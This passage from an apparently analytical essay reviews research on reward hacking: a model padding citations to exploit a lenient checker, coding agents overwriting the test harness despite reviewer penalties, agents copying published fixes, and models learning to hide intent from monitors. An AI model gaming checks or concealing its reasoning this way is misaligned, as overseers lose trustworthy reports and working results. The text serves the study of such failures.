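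The scores also don't penalise an agent for citing every document it receives. All the cited numbers exist, replacing all the documents at once should change the agent's judgement, and citing more text can only make its answer look better supported.

### Which errors in a process checker do the damage

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the harm from such gaps on a task where a program can calculate the right score for an explanation. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action, using ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features behind it. Only 124,416 situations are possible, so the program can work out every smallest set of features that is enough to settle each decision.

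The exact score is again F1, here combining the share of cited features that matter with the share of necessary features that the model cites. Small penalties apply for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision, citing exactly those three earns 1. Citing those three plus five others earns 0.55, because only three of the eight cited features matter.

The researchers weakened this checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, using a method like GRPO. The exact program also scored every attempt, but only the control group used those scores for training. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on rules not used in training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two training runs.

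| Checker used in training | Chance of preferring the worse of two explanations | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Counts necessary features cited and ignores surplus ones | 13% | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 4% | 0.821 |
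| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature at random 30% of the time | 31% | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the rules | 2% to 4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model reads which features the explanation cites | 9% | 0.865 |

The model learned to cite surplus features when trained with either of the two checkers that ignored them. With the first, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The checker's score rose to almost 1, while the true score fell below its starting point. When trained with the exact score, the model cited about four features at the end.

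The checker that scored only the decision did harm because it gave the model almost nothing to learn from. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so all the attempts in a group got the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The model's reasons could drift without the checker detecting it. In a later run on different software, the true score ended 0.094 below the control, while the checker still gave near-perfect scores.

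A checker can misjudge the overall level of quality and still work. The version with outdated rules scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low but usually ranked them correctly, and a group comparison mostly uses the ranking. In a single run, the language model checker also did no measurable harm, although it scored explanations too generously at the start.

The researchers summarise the damage as

**loss of true score ≈ b × chance of a wrong ranking × share of steps with a training signal**

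Here b is 1.81 for a checker that overrates explanations and 0.77 for one that underrates them. With a 20% chance of a wrong ranking and a signal in 60% of steps, the model loses about 0.22 with the first checker and 0.09 with the second. Overrating rewards something the model can easily produce, such as extra citations, so training pushes the model to produce more of it. Underrating mostly withholds credit that good work deserved, which wastes training but doesn't push the model towards any particular behaviour.

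The researchers fitted the formula to the first set of runs after those runs had finished. They then ran ten further tests, on other software and with two models, of the checker that checks only whether the cited features are enough. The loss was always positive but smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Generous checkers again did more damage for a given error rate. The ratio between the two kinds was 3.2 instead of 2.3, but its interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so only the direction is fairly secure.

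The padding model also kept padding its citations on real access policies. It had the highest F1 of any version there, because citing nearly everything happened to score well. Its low precision showed only when the researchers looked at precision and recall separately.

This task is simpler than most agent work, since the model explains a decision and takes no actions. But the researchers' main advice should carry over to agents, because it needs no training run. They recommend writing pairs of good and bad attempts, including padded ones, and counting how often the process checker prefers the worse one before using it.

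### Tests alone, or tests plus a reviewer

For coding agents, the most important comparison is how often an agent cheats when trained on tests alone versus on tests plus a review of its work. Few studies make this comparison. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists projects that score each action, grade a finished patch against a rubric, or combine a learned reviewer with tests, but its survey describes how these rewards work and does not report cheating rates.

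The most comparable study is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A loophole let the model's program replace the function that ran the tests. They compared training with no reviewer, with a larger language model reviewing each program, and with a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. When the reviewer or probe flagged an attempt, the model lost reward. They ran each version ten times, each time with the problems in a different order.

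Most runs ended in cheating despite the penalty. With the language-model reviewer, the model's real programming ability ended slightly higher than it began, but far below that of a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it ended slightly lower than it began. Penalizing a model for what its visible reasoning reveals can also teach it to hide its intent, which is why METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against that reasoning.

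The researchers then replaced the reviewer with an artificial one that had the correct verdicts but randomly gave some wrong ones. Versions that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real reviewers, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a reviewer's errors only if they follow a pattern.

That seems to conflict with the damage random errors did in the explanation task, but the reason is probably that errors spoiled a larger share of the scores there. A reviewer that is right 90% of the time misjudges one attempt in ten, whereas misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of the scores.

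Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% reviewer by comparing expected rewards. Cheating earns 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if it succeeds 35% of the time. A penalty of 3 reproduces both numbers. With that penalty, and errors equally likely in both directions, honest work pays better when

**reviewer's accuracy > 1 − (chance of honest success) / 2**

The reviewer must be right more than 82.5% of the time when the success rate is 35%, and more than 95% of the time when it is 10%. Hard problems therefore need a more accurate reviewer. This is consistent with the finding that adding easier problems to the training set reduced cheating, and with the rise in gaming on the harder tasks in Thaman's benchmark, although those models were no longer in training.

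Better-designed reviewers did help. A probe trained on examples of this exact cheat from earlier runs suppressed it. In two other settings, medical chat and biography writing, improved designs in some cases brought gaming down to its level before training. But researchers who already have examples of a cheat could often remove the loophole instead. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which uses a similar loophole to test a method that works on the model's internal activity, concedes that it is generally simpler to deny the agent permission to change the tests.

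Thaman tested such precautions by moving the grader's files out of reach, making the checks on submitted work stricter, varying the intermediate results and verifying each step. The exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). He tested finished models, so the results don't show whether an agent in training would eventually find another exploit.

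Some shortcuts are harder to block. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, describes how agents repairing bugs in public software sometimes downloaded the published fix and built their patch from it. The patch passed the tests, but the agent had not worked out the repair from the bug report. Xiaomi responded by adding training data, preparing the environments, deliberately trying to break them, and auditing throughout training. Honest programmers also read a project's code online, so the auditor has to check what the agent downloaded and how it used it.

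### Records that the supplier keeps

The citations in Proof-of-Use resemble open-book accounting, in which the client may inspect the records behind a supplier's bills, as under NEC4 Option C. The citation score works like the weaker audits in the Australian alliances, which confirmed that suppliers had spent the money but not that the spending was reasonable. An agent can validly cite a document it never used, just as a crew can submit a complete and accurate timesheet for a day it spent waiting.

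The evidence score is a stronger audit than a client can usually carry out. A client can't rebuild a viaduct without the second crane to find out whether the project needed it, but during training, researchers can replay a step with one document changed and see whether the agent's judgement changes.

Construction records have a different advantage because the supplier doesn't write all of them. Invoices come from other firms, payments pass through a bank, and a false entry may be fraud. The agent writes all its own citations, and training reinforces whatever kind raises the score, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Once citations earn reward, training would produce neat ones whether or not the agent used its sources, so they are no longer good evidence that it did.

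A log of the files an agent opened or the pages it downloaded is closer to a bank statement, because the computer running the agent writes it. But it doesn't show whether the agent used what it read. Researchers can also keep one check out of the reward. Arunkumar and colleagues discovered the padding because they scored attempts with an exact program while the model was learning from a weaker checker, and VeriGate found overfitting to its step judge by marking the same solutions with another judge. On HS2, the comparable check was the audit of the suppliers' costs, which fell far behind the spending.
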